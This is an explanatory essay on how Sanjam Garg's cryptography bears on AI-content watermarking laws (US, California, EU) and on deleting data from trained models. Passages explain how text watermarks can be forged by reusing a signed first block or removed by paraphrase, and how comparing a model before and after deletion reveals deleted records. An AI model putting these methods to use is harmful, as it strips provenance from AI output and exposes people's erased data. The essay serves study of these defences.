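# What Sanjam Garg's cryptographic results imply for marking AI content and erasing data from AI models

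## Garg's research, the cryptography it uses, and the 2023 US executive order

Governments have begun to ask companies that build generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video, to mark their systems' output so that people can tell it from human work. They also want the companies to erase a person's data on request, even after the data has been used to train a model. Neither request defines what counts as compliance. Cryptographers, who study how parties that distrust each other can keep secrets and prove things, are used to answering such questions with exact definitions. Sanjam Garg, a cryptographer at the University of California, Berkeley, has worked on both marking AI content and erasing data from models.

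Garg received his doctorate from the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2013. According to NDTV's *IIT Delhi Graduate Wins ACM Award for Breakthrough Cryptography Tech*, his dissertation won a prize from the Association for Computing Machinery for tools that make program code unintelligible while it still runs correctly. His papers have since won best-paper awards at the main cryptography conferences. He took an additional post at NTT Research, a corporate laboratory, in May 2021, according to NTT Research's *Dr. Sanjam Garg*. His co-authors include Shafi Goldwasser, one of the inventors of the zero-knowledge proof.

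In 2020 Garg, Goldwasser and Prashant Vasudevan published a formal definition of data deletion, motivated by laws such as Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). In 2023 Jaiden Fairoze, Garg and four colleagues built a watermark for AI text that anyone can check but only the model's provider can embed, which is relevant to the duty to mark AI content in Article 50 of the EU AI Act. The same year Garg and several of those colleagues designed proofs that a model was trained on a stated dataset using a stated procedure.

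### Signatures, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can make for a message and that anyone can check with the matching public key. RSA, a scheme from the 1970s, can be illustrated with small numbers. The signer picks two primes, 3 and 11, publishes their product 33 along with the exponent 3, and keeps the exponent 7 secret. To sign the message 4, she computes 4⁷ and takes the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 16. Anyone can check this signature by cubing it to get 4,096 and dividing by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4, the original message. Anyone who can factor 33 into its two primes can also work out the secret exponent. Real keys use products of 600 digits or more, and their security depends on nobody being able to factor such numbers in a practical amount of time.

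A commitment is a short value that fixes a dataset or model, so that nobody can swap it later, without revealing it. In a sealed auction, for example, a bidder adds a long random string to her price and runs both through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short fingerprint. She publishes the fingerprint. Her rivals cannot read the price from it, and the random string stops them from hashing every plausible price and looking for a match. When bidding closes, she reveals the price and the string, and everyone recomputes the fingerprint to check that it matches. To change her bid, she would have to find a second input with the same fingerprint. A 256-bit fingerprint can fix a file of any size, including the whole training set of a language model.

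A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the data behind it. Suppose Alice knows how to colour a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match, and wants to convince Bob without showing him the colouring. She shuffles the three colours at random, then publishes a separate commitment to the colour of each country. Bob picks a border at random, Alice opens the commitments for the two countries on either side, and Bob checks that their colours differ. Then she reshuffles and they start again. Bob sees only two different random colours each time, so he learns nothing about the colouring. If no valid colouring exists, at least one border must fail, so on a map with 100 borders Bob has at least a 1% chance of catching Alice in each round. After 2,000 rounds, her chance of escaping is at most about two in a billion. Mathematicians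 can translate any statement with an efficiently checkable proof into a map-colouring problem, so the method extends in principle to statements about how someone trained a model, though the computation required may be impractical.

### What a security theorem promises

A theorem in this field has three parts: a definition of security, an assumption that some problem is hard to compute, and a proof that anyone who breaks the scheme could also solve the hard problem. Mantri and Wang (2026), in *Watermarking for Generative Models*, a set of lecture notes from a course at MIT, give a compact case. Their assumption concerns a keyed function F whose outputs look random. An adversary A may query either F with a hidden key k or a truly random function R, and must guess which one it has. The function is pseudorandom if every adversary with a realistic running time satisfies

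Pr[A outputs 1 when querying F] − Pr[A outputs 1 when querying R] ≤ 2^(−λ),

where λ, the security parameter, sets the strength. At λ = 128 the adversary's advantage is at most about 3 in 10³⁹.

Such a function can be used to authenticate messages. The tag for message m is F(m), and a receiver who shares the key recomputes it. The scheme is secure if nobody who has seen many messages with their tags can produce the right tag for a new message. If a forger could do this, we could distinguish F from a truly random function by running the forger against an unknown function and checking whether its forgery is correct. Against a truly random function, the forger could succeed only by luck, since the function's value at a new point is independent of all the others. A forger who succeeds more often would therefore reveal that the function was F, which contradicts the assumption that F can't be distinguished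 from a random function.

Such a guarantee can fail even when the proof is correct, because the assumption behind it may be false. In 2013 Garg, Craig Gentry and Shai Halevi proposed a new kind of mathematical encoding and built a key-exchange protocol on it. Within three years, Yupu Hu and Huiwen Jia had broken that protocol.

The definition may also cover fewer attacks than its users suppose, as the toy signature above shows. An outsider who has seen that 16 signs the message 4 can square both numbers. The new message is 16, and the new signature is 256, which leaves 25 after division by 33. This signature is valid, since 25³ leaves 16 after the same division, so the outsider has signed a new message without the secret key. This is not a break under a definition that only requires that an outsider, with no earlier signatures to study, be unable to sign a randomly chosen message. Cryptographers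 since the 1980s have used a definition that does count it, in which the attacker may request signatures on messages of its choice and wins by signing any other message. Practical versions of RSA prevent this attack by hashing the message before signing it.

A theorem covers only what its definition says, which may not match the ordinary words of a statute. In *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, an abstract for a talk on the 2020 paper, Garg warns that his framework does not express current law, which he calls "rather vague" on the matter. He offers it as a set of precise options for what the law could reasonably expect, or what a future law could require outright.

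### Executive Order 14110 and synthetic content

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The Federal Register published it two days later as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Section 4.5 dealt with synthetic content, meaning images, video, audio and text that algorithms have generated or significantly modified.

Section 4.5 set a sequence of tasks for federal bodies. The Commerce Department had 240 days, until late June 2024, to report to the White House on existing and possible methods for authenticating content and tracking its provenance (its origin and history of changes), labelling synthetic content, and detecting it. The report also had to cover ways to stop generative AI from producing child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent, and ways to test and audit all these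 tools. Commerce then had 180 days to turn the report into guidance. Within a further 180 days, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, had to tell agencies how to label and authenticate the digital content they publish. The council that writes federal purchasing rules was then to consider amending them to match. Section 4.5 did not require private companies to mark their output, although purchasing rules might have pushed suppliers to do so.

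The order defined watermarking as "embedding information, which is typically difficult to remove, into outputs created by AI" to verify their authenticity, provenance or later modification. This is less precise than a cryptographic definition. "Typically difficult to remove" describes robustness, meaning that a detector still finds the watermark after someone changes the content, but it doesn't specify the kind or amount of change. The definition also doesn't require that outsiders be unable to forge the watermark, or specify whether the public or only the provider can check it. These are inferences from the order's text, not findings from Garg's papers. The order also mentions zero-knowledge proofs, but only in a list of privacy-enhancing technologies, and it doesn't link them to watermarks or training records.

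### Authenticating real content and recognising synthetic content

Section 4.5 of the order opened with two aims that call for different tools: to establish the authenticity and provenance of content produced by or for the federal government, and to foster ways of identifying and labelling content produced by AI systems.

Ordinary digital signatures achieve the first aim for as long as the signature stays attached. If the National Weather Service signs a storm map, anyone with its public key can confirm the source, and the check fails if somebody redraws the storm's path. If somebody removes the signature, a doubtful reader can still check the agency's own site. The publisher wants the signature to stay attached. A valid signature shows only who signed the map, not whether the map is accurate.

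For the second aim, by contrast, a person may want the label gone, for example to pass off an AI image as a photograph. Mantri and Wang illustrate this problem with a first, failed attempt at a watermark, in which the model generates a text and appends an authentication tag. The scheme provably detects every text that still carries its tag, and almost never flags a text that the model did not write. But it is useless because anyone can delete the tag. The proof is sound, but the definition it relies on does not include an attacker who edits the text. Mantri and Wang conclude that the mark has to be inside the content itself.

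Such a watermark can withstand a hostile user to some extent, but it works only if the provider that runs the model embeds it. Without a watermark, the only option is to detect AI output after the fact by looking for statistical traces of machine writing. Mantri and Wang expect this to become less realistic as AI output grows closer to human output. Such detection can also misidentify human writing as AI-generated.

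The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's technical agency, published its final report, *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content*, in November 2024. The report separates provenance tracking, which records where content came from through watermarks or attached metadata, from synthetic content detection, which looks for those records or for other signs of AI. The two categories overlap because a hidden watermark is useless without a detector. The report uses the term "content authentication" only for showing that non-synthetic content is genuine.

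NIST mainly concluded that no single technique offers a comprehensive solution. It suggested combining tools, such as a hidden watermark that survives sharing across several platforms and signed metadata that carries more detail but may be lost along the way. It also cautioned that researchers had not fully examined how well many of the methods work, that most might be years away from wide use on mobile devices, and that a genuine picture can still mislead when presented out of context. NIST gave regulators a survey of options but set no threshold that a watermark must pass.

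### Revocation and the rules that followed

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, two months after NIST's report came out. OMB's instructions to agencies were not due until June 2025, so the revocation removed the deadline for the easier of the two aims, the one that existing signature technology could have met. NIST's report is still available but was never binding.

No federal requirement to mark AI content has replaced the 2023 order. In December 2025 Trump signed another order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which told the Attorney General to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), an August briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis, described federal efforts on synthetic content as still at an early stage. WilmerHale's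 *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that heads of leading AI companies met Trump at the end of September and endorsed industry self-regulation over government oversight.

California has gone furthest in the other direction. Its AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024 and amended in 2025, took effect on 2 August 2026. The state then rewrote it through SB 1000, which became law and took effect on 30 September. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) sets out the changes. The act used to cover only systems with more than a million monthly users and now covers any generative AI system that the public in California can use. Providers no longer have to offer users a visible label, but they must still embed a "latent disclosure", a machine-readable mark that gives the provider's name, the system and its version, the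 time of creation and a unique identifier. They must also give the public a free tool for checking the mark, or point people to a suitable tool from someone else.

| Date | Step under California's act |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Large providers must embed latent disclosures and offer a free detection tool |
| 30 September 2026 | SB 1000 extends the duties to smaller providers and drops the visible-label option |
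| 1 January 2027 | Large online platforms must detect provenance data and show it to users; sites that host AI systems may not knowingly offer ones without latent disclosures |
| 1 January 2028 | Makers of cameras and recorders must let users include provenance disclosures in what they capture |
| 1 January 2029 | A temporary exemption for assistive technology ends |

The timetable covers both of the order's aims. An analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1000* (2026), describes the state's plan as labelling all AI content "fake", labelling a significant portion of real content "real", and displaying both labels online. Camera makers can use signatures to help label real content. Labelling AI content is harder because, according to the committee, screenshots, file compression and ordinary image editors strip watermarks fairly easily. A user can also fake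 a watermark by running a genuine photograph through an AI system that adds the mark and changes nothing else. Unforgeable signatures would not prevent this, since the provider's own system applies the mark.

As far as the technology allows, SB 1000 requires providers to embed a mark that nobody can remove, or that is at least "extraordinarily difficult to remove". Like the federal definition, the act does not specify which changes the mark must survive. It lists minor modifications, such as cropping, resizing and colour changes, only to exempt AI systems that make no other edits from having to mark the result. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) also lists a ban on deleting digital watermarks among the measures signed on 30 September.

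The act requires providers to mark images, video and audio, but not text. The Assembly committee noted that standards for watermarking text are much less clear than those for pictures. A provider in California would therefore not fulfill any duty under the act by using Garg's text watermark, whereas Article 50 of the EU AI Act does cover text.

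## Publicly detectable watermarks and the EU duty to mark AI output

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable format, so that others can detect it as artificial. The technical solutions must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", allowing for cost and the state of the art. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. An amending regulation adopted that July gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to comply (Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri, *Watermarking*, 2026).

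The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), published on 10 June, contains the practical detail. Signing it is voluntary. According to the Commission, about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, and a provider that does not sign must show national authorities that its own measures are adequate.

### Watermarks with one secret key

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software draws one at random. Most text watermarks change only the source of that randomness. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the method in its Claude models, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. A secret key and the few preceding words determine each random choice, and anyone with the key can check whether the choices in a text match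 it.

In the simplest version, the software uses the key and the preceding tokens to give every candidate token a score of 0 or 1. It then draws two candidates and keeps the one with the higher score. Suppose two next words are equally likely. Half the time both draws produce the same word, which scores 1 with probability 1/2. When the draws differ, at least one scores 1 with probability 3/4. The average score is therefore 0.625, compared with 0.5 in unmarked text. Delbianco and colleagues give the general formula as 1/2 + (1 − C)/4, where C is the sum of the squared probabilities of the candidates. When only one word is possible, C equals 1 and the signal disappears. SynthID-Text runs several such rounds for each token.

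The detector needs the same key as the generator. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues raise two objections to this in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*. A patient who wants to know whether an AI wrote a summary of her medical record may not want to send it to the provider. And if someone accuses a provider in court of generating harmful text, the provider would be testing for its own mark. Publishing the key would solve both problems, but anyone could then mark any text. Forgers could cause many false positives, and a provider could no longer disown text that its model did not write.

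### A signature hidden in the text

The scheme that Fairoze, Garg and colleagues propose replaces the shared key with a digital signature. The provider hides it in the text as follows:

1. The model writes a first block of tokens, t, in the ordinary way.
2. The provider hashes this block and signs the hash, which gives Sign(H1(t)).
3. An error-correcting code adds redundancy to the signature, and a second hash of the same block masks the result: c = H2(t) XOR Encode(Sign(H1(t))). XOR flips each bit of the encoded signature wherever H2(t) has a 1.
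4. The model writes the next block, and a third hash reduces it to one bit. If that bit differs from the next bit of c, the provider discards the block and samples another. It repeats this until the text carries all of c.

About half of all candidate blocks hash to the required bit, so each bit takes two attempts on average. Encoded signatures contain regularities, so the mask H2(t) scrambles them to make the required bits look random. Choosing blocks to match random-looking bits leaves the distribution of the text almost unchanged.

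The detector can check a text without the model or any secret. It tries each position as a possible start, hashes the blocks that follow to recover c, removes the mask, corrects errors and verifies the signature with the public key.

Sometimes only one next word is likely. After "The largest carnivore of the Cretaceous period was the Tyrannosaurus", the next word is almost certainly "Rex", and if "Rex" hashes to the wrong bit, resampling could go on forever. The software therefore stops after a set number of attempts and accepts the closest block it has found, and the error-correcting code repairs the wrong bit at detection. The code is used here to correct errors made during generation, not later edits.

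### What the scheme guarantees

Fairoze and colleagues prove four properties, including completeness and distortion-freeness. Completeness means that the detector has only a negligible probability of missing an unedited watermarked text that is at least as long as the first block plus all the blocks that carry the signature. Distortion-freeness means that nobody with realistic computing power can tell watermarked from ordinary output without the public key. This second property assumes that the model never gives any particular block a probability above 2^(−α). Anyone trying to tell the two kinds of output apart then has an advantage over guessing that shrinks exponentially as α grows.

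In the definition of unforgeability, the attacker has the public key and can request any number of watermarked texts. She breaks the scheme if she produces a text that passes the detector and shares no run of ℓ tokens with any text she received. Anyone who could do this could also forge the underlying signature.

The watermark survives any editing that leaves 2L consecutive tokens unchanged. The run must be twice L because it may begin partway through one signature and must still contain a complete one. The team calls this "weak robustness", in contrast to robustness against rewrites that keep the same meaning.

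The unforgeability guarantee is limited because the signature covers only the first block, which was 16 or 32 characters long in the experiments. Every hash function is public, so an outsider could copy a genuine first block and its signature, then resample different text after the block until it carried the same signature. The definition does not count this as a forgery, because the two texts share the first block. Fairoze and colleagues do not discuss this case, but it follows from their definition and detection procedure. They do note that a provider can require a longer overlap. That would narrow the gap, but a provider accused over the remaining text would still have trouble disowning it.

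### The experiments

The team tested text quality on the openly available model Mistral 7B, with prompts from a collection of news-like web pages. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 250 completions per setting on a scale from 0 to 100. Every method, including generation without a watermark, averaged between 27 and 40, and individual scores varied widely. Such a coarse test would catch obvious damage, but the claim that nobody can tell watermarked text from unwatermarked text depends on the theorem and its assumption about the model.

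The signature was 328 bits long, or 360 with enough redundancy to correct two errors. Embedding it required about 1,000 tokens with 16-character blocks and about 2,000 with 32-character blocks. The researchers prevented the model from stopping before the signature was complete, so these lengths do not reflect how much it would have written otherwise.

The model must sample an expected 2^β × (λ/β) × ℓ characters, where λ is the number of bits to embed, β the number of bits per block and ℓ the block length in characters. With 328 bits and 16-character blocks, this comes to 10,496 characters for either one or two bits per block. Doubling the block length doubles the expected number of characters, and the measured times followed this pattern. Generation was slower than without a watermark but about twice as fast as with an earlier secret-key scheme by Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir. Detection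 took about a hundredth of a second, compared with 10 to 10,000 seconds for the earlier scheme, partly because the software already had the signature's starting position.

### The 200-token threshold

Under the European Commission's Code, signatories must watermark free-form text, such as a chat reply, if it is longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. Fairoze and colleagues did not design for this threshold, but their figures suggest that a 328-bit signature would not fit into 200 tokens. At one bit per block, the signature needs 328 blocks, and each block is at least one token long.

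Packing more bits into each block quickly increases the amount of sampling needed. Twenty-one blocks of nine tokens, each carrying 16 bits, would hold the signature in 189 tokens. But each block would take about 65,536 attempts, so the model would have to sample about 12 million tokens to write one short answer. The scheme therefore can't cover ordinary chat replies. Under the Code, a provider's marking techniques are judged together, so a provider could add a public signature to long documents and use another technique for short ones.

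### Who may run the detector

Signatories must offer a free detector and give the general public access to it wherever the public may see the content. The detector can be a public specification, a program or an online service. A publicly detectable watermark would suit a public specification well, but the Code makes an exception to public access for free-form text. Because detectors for such text are less reliable and may mislead, providers may limit them to verified experts, including regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers. Providers may keep this restriction only until more reliable detectors become the state of the art.

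The Code also requires security measures where uncontrolled access could compromise the marking. With a secret-key watermark, a downloadable detector might expose the key, and an attacker can use even an online detector to learn which changes defeat the watermark. A public-key detector does not help anyone forge a signature, but someone removing the mark could still use it to check that the removal had worked.

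The Code uses procedural rules to address the two problems that Fairoze and colleagues raised. Providers must delete submitted text immediately after checking it. Users can download a digitally signed result with a hash of the text and a timestamp, so a provider cannot later deny what its detector reported. The signed result does not prove that the detector reported correctly, and outsiders depend on supervisory authorities, which can demand access to the provider's tools, to check that.

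Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that the Code's second draft made a publicly readable watermark mandatory for audio, images and video. In the final version, this watermark is one of several ways for providers to make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027. It only has to indicate which detector to use, and the Code doesn't require it to be unforgeable.

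### What providers deployed in 2026

Anthropic signed the Code and applies its text watermark worldwide. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the text detector was in private preview as of early December 2026, open to eligible organisations such as regulators, media and researchers, and to some businesses that must check their own Claude output. The company plans to widen access but gives no date.

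For files, Claude instead attaches signed metadata in the format of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry standard that camera makers also use. Anyone can check the signature with a free tool, which is the kind of public verification Fairoze and colleagues wanted. But because the signature is in the metadata and not in the content itself, a screenshot or a change of file format can remove it. OpenAI combines the same two kinds of mark for images. The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* reports that OpenAI joined C2PA and adopted Google's SynthID image watermark in May 2026.

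Critics have focused on how little a detected mark proves. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* argues that Claude's marking is narrower than press coverage suggested. Anthropic itself warns that a positive result may mean only that Claude translated or summarised a person's writing, and that a negative result does not show that a human wrote the text. CREATe, a copyright research centre, notes that a developer has already released a tool he says removes the watermark.

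### Whether a watermark can survive editing

Signatories must make their marks robust, where technically feasible, to ordinary changes such as word substitution, paraphrasing, and translation into another language and back. They must also assess deliberate copying, removal and regeneration. The public-key scheme handles such changes poorly because each block's hash depends on all the blocks before it, so one changed word can corrupt every later bit of the same signature. Fairoze and colleagues concede that an unrestricted attacker can easily remove the watermark, and they recommend the scheme for long texts where robustness is not a concern.

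A secret-key watermark weakens more gradually as text is edited. Suppose each score depends on its own token and the h tokens before it. If an editor replaces a share δ of the tokens at random, a fraction (1 − δ)^(h+1) of the signal remains. SynthID-Text generally uses four preceding tokens, so replacing 10% of the tokens leaves 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of the signal.

The formulas in Delbianco and colleagues show what this means near the Code's threshold for the simple one-round watermark, with two equally likely words at every step. To keep false alarms below 1%, the detector should flag a 200-token text only if its average score exceeds a cut-off of 0.607. Unedited text averages 0.625, just above the cut-off. After 10% of the words change, the average falls to 0.574, and the detector misses most such texts. At 2,000 tokens, the cut-off drops to 0.534, and the detector easily catches the edited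 text. Using several rounds per token should improve these figures. In their own simulation, Delbianco and colleagues also found that texts of around 200 tokens can be too short for a reliable result after ordinary editing.

Hanlin Zhang and colleagues proved a more general limit in *Watermarks in the Sand*. Under certain assumptions, no watermark can survive every attack that preserves the text's quality, even if the detector stays secret. The theorem assumes that the attacker can judge whether a text is still a good answer to the prompt and can make small changes that often preserve its quality. It also assumes that repeated changes eventually range across all the good answers. The attacker keeps each change that passes the quality check, and the text ends up as a nearly random good answer, unrelated to the watermarked original.

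Each premise is open to question. An automatic judge may overlook errors that matter in a contract or a medical note, and small changes may never lead from one line of argument to a very different one. The attack also takes effort that a student or a spammer may not be willing to make. Delbianco and colleagues stress that the theorem does not make deployed watermarks useless. It rules out a universal guarantee but allows guarantees against specified kinds of editing.

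### Pseudorandom codes and the black-box result

Pseudorandom codes, which Christ and Gunn introduced in 2024, offer guarantees of this limited kind. They are error-correcting codes whose codewords look random to anyone without the key. In a watermark, the bits of a codeword replace the random draws that select the model's words, so the text carries a copy of the codeword with some errors. Editing the text adds more errors, but the decoder can still recognise the codeword if they stay within the code's limits.

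Christ and Gunn's code tolerates substitutions in a fixed percentage of bits, however long the text is. Insertions and deletions are harder to handle because they shift everything that follows. In *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) built the first public-key code over binary strings that handles them, but the number of edits it tolerates grows more slowly than the text. If the limit grew with the square root of the length, for example, a text 100 times as long would tolerate only 10 times as many edits. "Public-key" here means that the public key creates codewords, but detecting them requires the secret key, so the construction does not give the public a detector.

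*Black-Box Crypto is Useless for Pseudorandom Codes* (Garg, Gunn and Wang, 2025) examines whether such codes can be built on the general foundations of cryptography. They can if the error rate is very low. The encoder writes many random strings, each followed by the output of a keyed pseudorandom function on that string, and the decoder looks for one pair that still matches. With pairs of 256 bits, a 1% chance of flipping each bit leaves about 8% of pairs intact, so a long codeword almost certainly contains an intact pair. At 10%, only about two pairs in a trillion stay intact. Shorter pairs would stay intact more often, but their strings would start to repeat and the codewords would no longer look random.

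Garg and his co-authors prove that no design of this general type can avoid the problem. They model the cryptographic tool as a perfectly random function that the encoder and decoder can both query. It helps only if both query it at the same point. The decoder may query a few points often, whatever text it receives, but the secret key could store the function's answers at those points. Any other query depends on the exact text received, and random errors make so many different texts possible that the decoder almost never queries a point the encoder queried. The function can therefore be removed with little loss. The remaining code would have to look random even to an attacker with unlimited computing power, which is impossible.

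The result covers almost every generic tool in cryptography, including one-way functions and public-key encryption, when the construction uses the tool as a black box, without relying on its inner workings. It limits the proofs and assumptions available to designers but does not attack any existing code. Designers can still rely on problems with more specific structure, such as learning parity with noise, the task of recovering a secret from many linear equations when some of the answers are wrong. Christ and Gunn's code relies on a strong version of the assumption that this problem is hard, or on a weaker version combined with a second assumption. But Garg and colleagues observe that every known pseudorandom code either has a distinguishing attack that runs in quasipolynomial time, far faster than exponential, or relies on an ad hoc assumption.

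Those distinguishing attacks could undermine the claim that nobody can notice the watermark without the key. The Code requires only that people cannot perceive the watermark. A provider could therefore comply with a watermark that software can reveal without the key, and the black-box theorem does not apply to such a watermark. This comparison is an inference from the two texts, and Garg's paper does not cover European law.

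Random bit flips are also a poor model of paraphrasing or translation, which can change every word. The Code lists both but sets no error rate, and signatories use their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist. Delbianco and colleagues propose that each provider publish a certificate stating the text lengths, languages and edits it tested, with separate error rates for wrongly attributing a text to its model and for wrongly ruling the model out. The detector would return one of three answers: watermark supported, not supported or inconclusive.

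## Deletion-compliance and erasure requests against trained models

Article 17 of the GDPR entitles people, under certain conditions, to have an organisation erase their personal data "without undue delay". It does not say what erasure means once the data has shaped something else, such as a trained model. Even deleting a single file can leave traces. If a server stores files side by side, the gap left by a deleted file may reveal its size and perhaps its owner. Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan therefore call an organisation deletion-compliant if, after it deletes a person's data, the world looks as if that person had never provided it.

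### The definition

The definition involves a data collector X, a deletion requester Y and an environment Z. The environment stands for everyone else, including other users and anyone trying to catch the collector out. The definition compares two runs:

1. In the real run, Y gives X some data and later asks X to delete all of it. Meanwhile, Z deals with X however it likes, adding data and making deletion requests of its own.
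2. In the ideal run, Y stays silent and never contacts X.

At the end of each run, a test D examines X's memory (its state) and everything Z has seen (its view). X is deletion-compliant if, for every Y, Z and D,

|Pr[D(state of X, view of Z) = 1 in the real run] − Pr[D(state of X, view of Z) = 1 in the ideal run]| ≤ negl(λ),

where negl(λ) is a quantity that shrinks faster than 1/λ, 1/λ² or any other power as the security parameter λ grows. Y and Z have realistic computing power, but D may have unlimited power.

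Y may not send messages to Z. To see why, suppose a collector uses a secret key to turn each customer's name into a pseudonym, and a customer opens a second account under her own pseudonym. If she deletes only the first account, the collector still holds a value from which it could recover her name, but it cannot know this. The rule excuses the collector in such cases.

Garg and his co-authors wrote the definition for honest collectors who want to check their own systems. Convincing an outsider that deletion took place requires other tools, because a dishonest collector could always keep a secret copy.

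### Systems that meet the definition

Ordinary database software may mark an entry as deleted but leave it in place. History-independent storage prevents this, because its layout in memory depends only on its current contents. An alphabetical list, for example, looks the same whether or not someone added a name and then removed it. Garg and his co-authors prove that a collector using such storage is deletion-compliant if it also gives each user a random authentication string. Without that string, an outsider could look up a user's record before the user deletes it, and still know it afterwards.

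Their machine-learning system stores its training data in the same way. When a user deletes a record, it updates the model so that the result has exactly the same distribution as a model trained without that record. Retraining from scratch always works, and faster methods exist for some kinds of model. The collector also has to hide when it first trains. If it always trained once it had 1,000 records, an environment that supplied 999 would trigger training only in the real run, where Y supplies one more. The collector therefore picks the number of records that triggers training at random between λ and 2λ. For one deletion, the two runs then differ by at most 1/λ plus a negligible term. At λ = 1,000 this bound is about 0.1%, which is small but not negligible in the formal sense.

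Differential privacy can avoid the need for any update. A procedure A is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[A(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(x′) ∈ S].

Since one record hardly affects the output, the collector can keep the output after deleting the record. The error is at most ε + 1/λ plus a negligible term. For k people who act independently, the bound is k times as large. With ε = 0.01 and λ = 1,000, the bound is 1.1% for one request and 55% for fifty, which is too high for the guarantee to mean much.

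A collector normally fails the test if it passes data on, because the data becomes part of the environment's view. Garg and his co-authors offer a conditional version of the test for cases such as a small storage company that rents space from a larger one. The small company forwards each deletion request. If the larger company handles deletion properly, the memories of both must end up as if the data had never arrived. Article 17(2) is similar but less demanding. It requires an organisation that has made data public to take "reasonable steps" to tell others processing it about the erasure request.

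### Retraining after the model is out

Suppose a hospital trains a classifier on 10,000 patient records and publishes the classifier. Anna, one of the patients, asks for erasure. The hospital deletes her record, retrains from scratch on the other 9,999, publishes the new model and destroys its copies of the old one. If the hospital's storage is history-independent, its memory now looks as it would have if Anna had never been a patient.

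But outsiders have already seen the old model, which Anna's record helped to shape. In the ideal run, they would have seen only a model trained without her, and the hospital would have had no reason to replace it. The environment's view therefore differs between the runs, so the hospital is not deletion-compliant. It could have avoided most of this difference by using differential privacy from the start. The hospital example is not from the 2020 paper, whose own machine-learning system never faces the problem because, as Godin and Lamontagne (2022) point out in *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy*, that system has no public interface for making predictions.

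### What two versions of a model reveal

Replacing the model can even expose Anna further. If a company publishes its total payroll before and after removing one employee's salary, anyone can work out that salary by subtracting. *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (Gao, Garg and colleagues, 2022) shows that comparing a model before and after a deletion can similarly reveal the deleted data, even when the developer retrains perfectly.

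In their basic test, the attacker receives two random training records and may query the model. The developer then deletes one of the two and retrains, and the attacker queries the new model and guesses which record was deleted. A random guess would be right half the time. The attacker picks the record on which the model's error has grown more, since the new model was not trained on the deleted record. A variant that doesn't require knowing the correct answers picks the record whose prediction has changed more.

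The team also tried to reconstruct deleted data using only queries to the model. Their targets included simple language models that predict each word from the one or two before it. The attacker queries the probability of every short word sequence before and after the deletion. Sequences whose probability has fallen must come from the deleted sentence, and the attacker joins them where their words overlap.

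| What the attacker tries to find | Model and data | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two records was deleted | Linear regression, house prices | 99.8% |
| Which of two records was deleted | Neural network, house prices | 80.4% |
| Which of two records was deleted | Random forest, breast cancer | 89.2% |
| Which of two records was deleted | Neural network, wine types | 54.2% |
| The complete deleted sentence | Language model using one preceding word | 62.0% |
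| The complete deleted sentence | Language model using two preceding words | 97.3% |

Most of the datasets in the first kind of test had fewer than 600 records, so each record had an unusually large influence. But the attack also identified most deletions from image classifiers trained on 15,000 or more pictures, even when the researchers deleted 100 at once. The language models were little more than tables of word counts, and the sentence attack would not transfer directly to a modern chatbot.

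Gao and colleagues also offer a weaker definition that would rule out these attacks. The requester stores two records and deletes one, and the environment must be unable to tell which. The environment may still learn that a deletion took place. The definition covers only what the environment can learn by querying the model and does not cover the collector's memory. Differential privacy satisfies the definition but needs more data and computation for the same accuracy, and the team left finding more efficient methods as an open problem.

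### Separating deletion from secrecy

Godin and Lamontagne object that the 2020 definition treats deletion and privacy as one requirement. A collector fails if it reveals a single bit about Y to anyone, even before Y asks for deletion. Social networks and messaging services could not pass, since their purpose is to show people each other's data. Garg and his co-authors had defended this strictness by arguing that a collector that discloses data can no longer ensure its deletion.

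Godin and Lamontagne's alternative requires only that someone who knows the environment's dealings with the collector could reproduce the collector's memory after the deletion, regardless of what outsiders have learned. The collector may therefore keep facts about Y only if others already have them. Any collector that uses only history-independent storage meets this requirement.

In *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten*, Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2022) find this too lenient. A bulletin board could keep Alice's post forever once another user had read it, and the hospital could keep its old model because it had already published that model. Godin and Lamontagne acknowledge that a collector could pass trivially by sending its entire memory to everyone, but they say their definition is meant for honest collectors.

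Cohen, Vasudevan and colleagues propose "deletion-as-control". The collector may use Alice's data freely until she asks for erasure. Afterwards, its memory may depend on her only through the effect she has already had on other people. The test is to replay everyone else's messages to a fresh copy of the collector. Some choice of random numbers must bring the copy to the same memory as the original, and that choice must look almost like an ordinary random one. The bulletin board must delete Alice's post but may keep a copy that Bob posted himself. The hospital passes by retraining, even though its old model is still in circulation.

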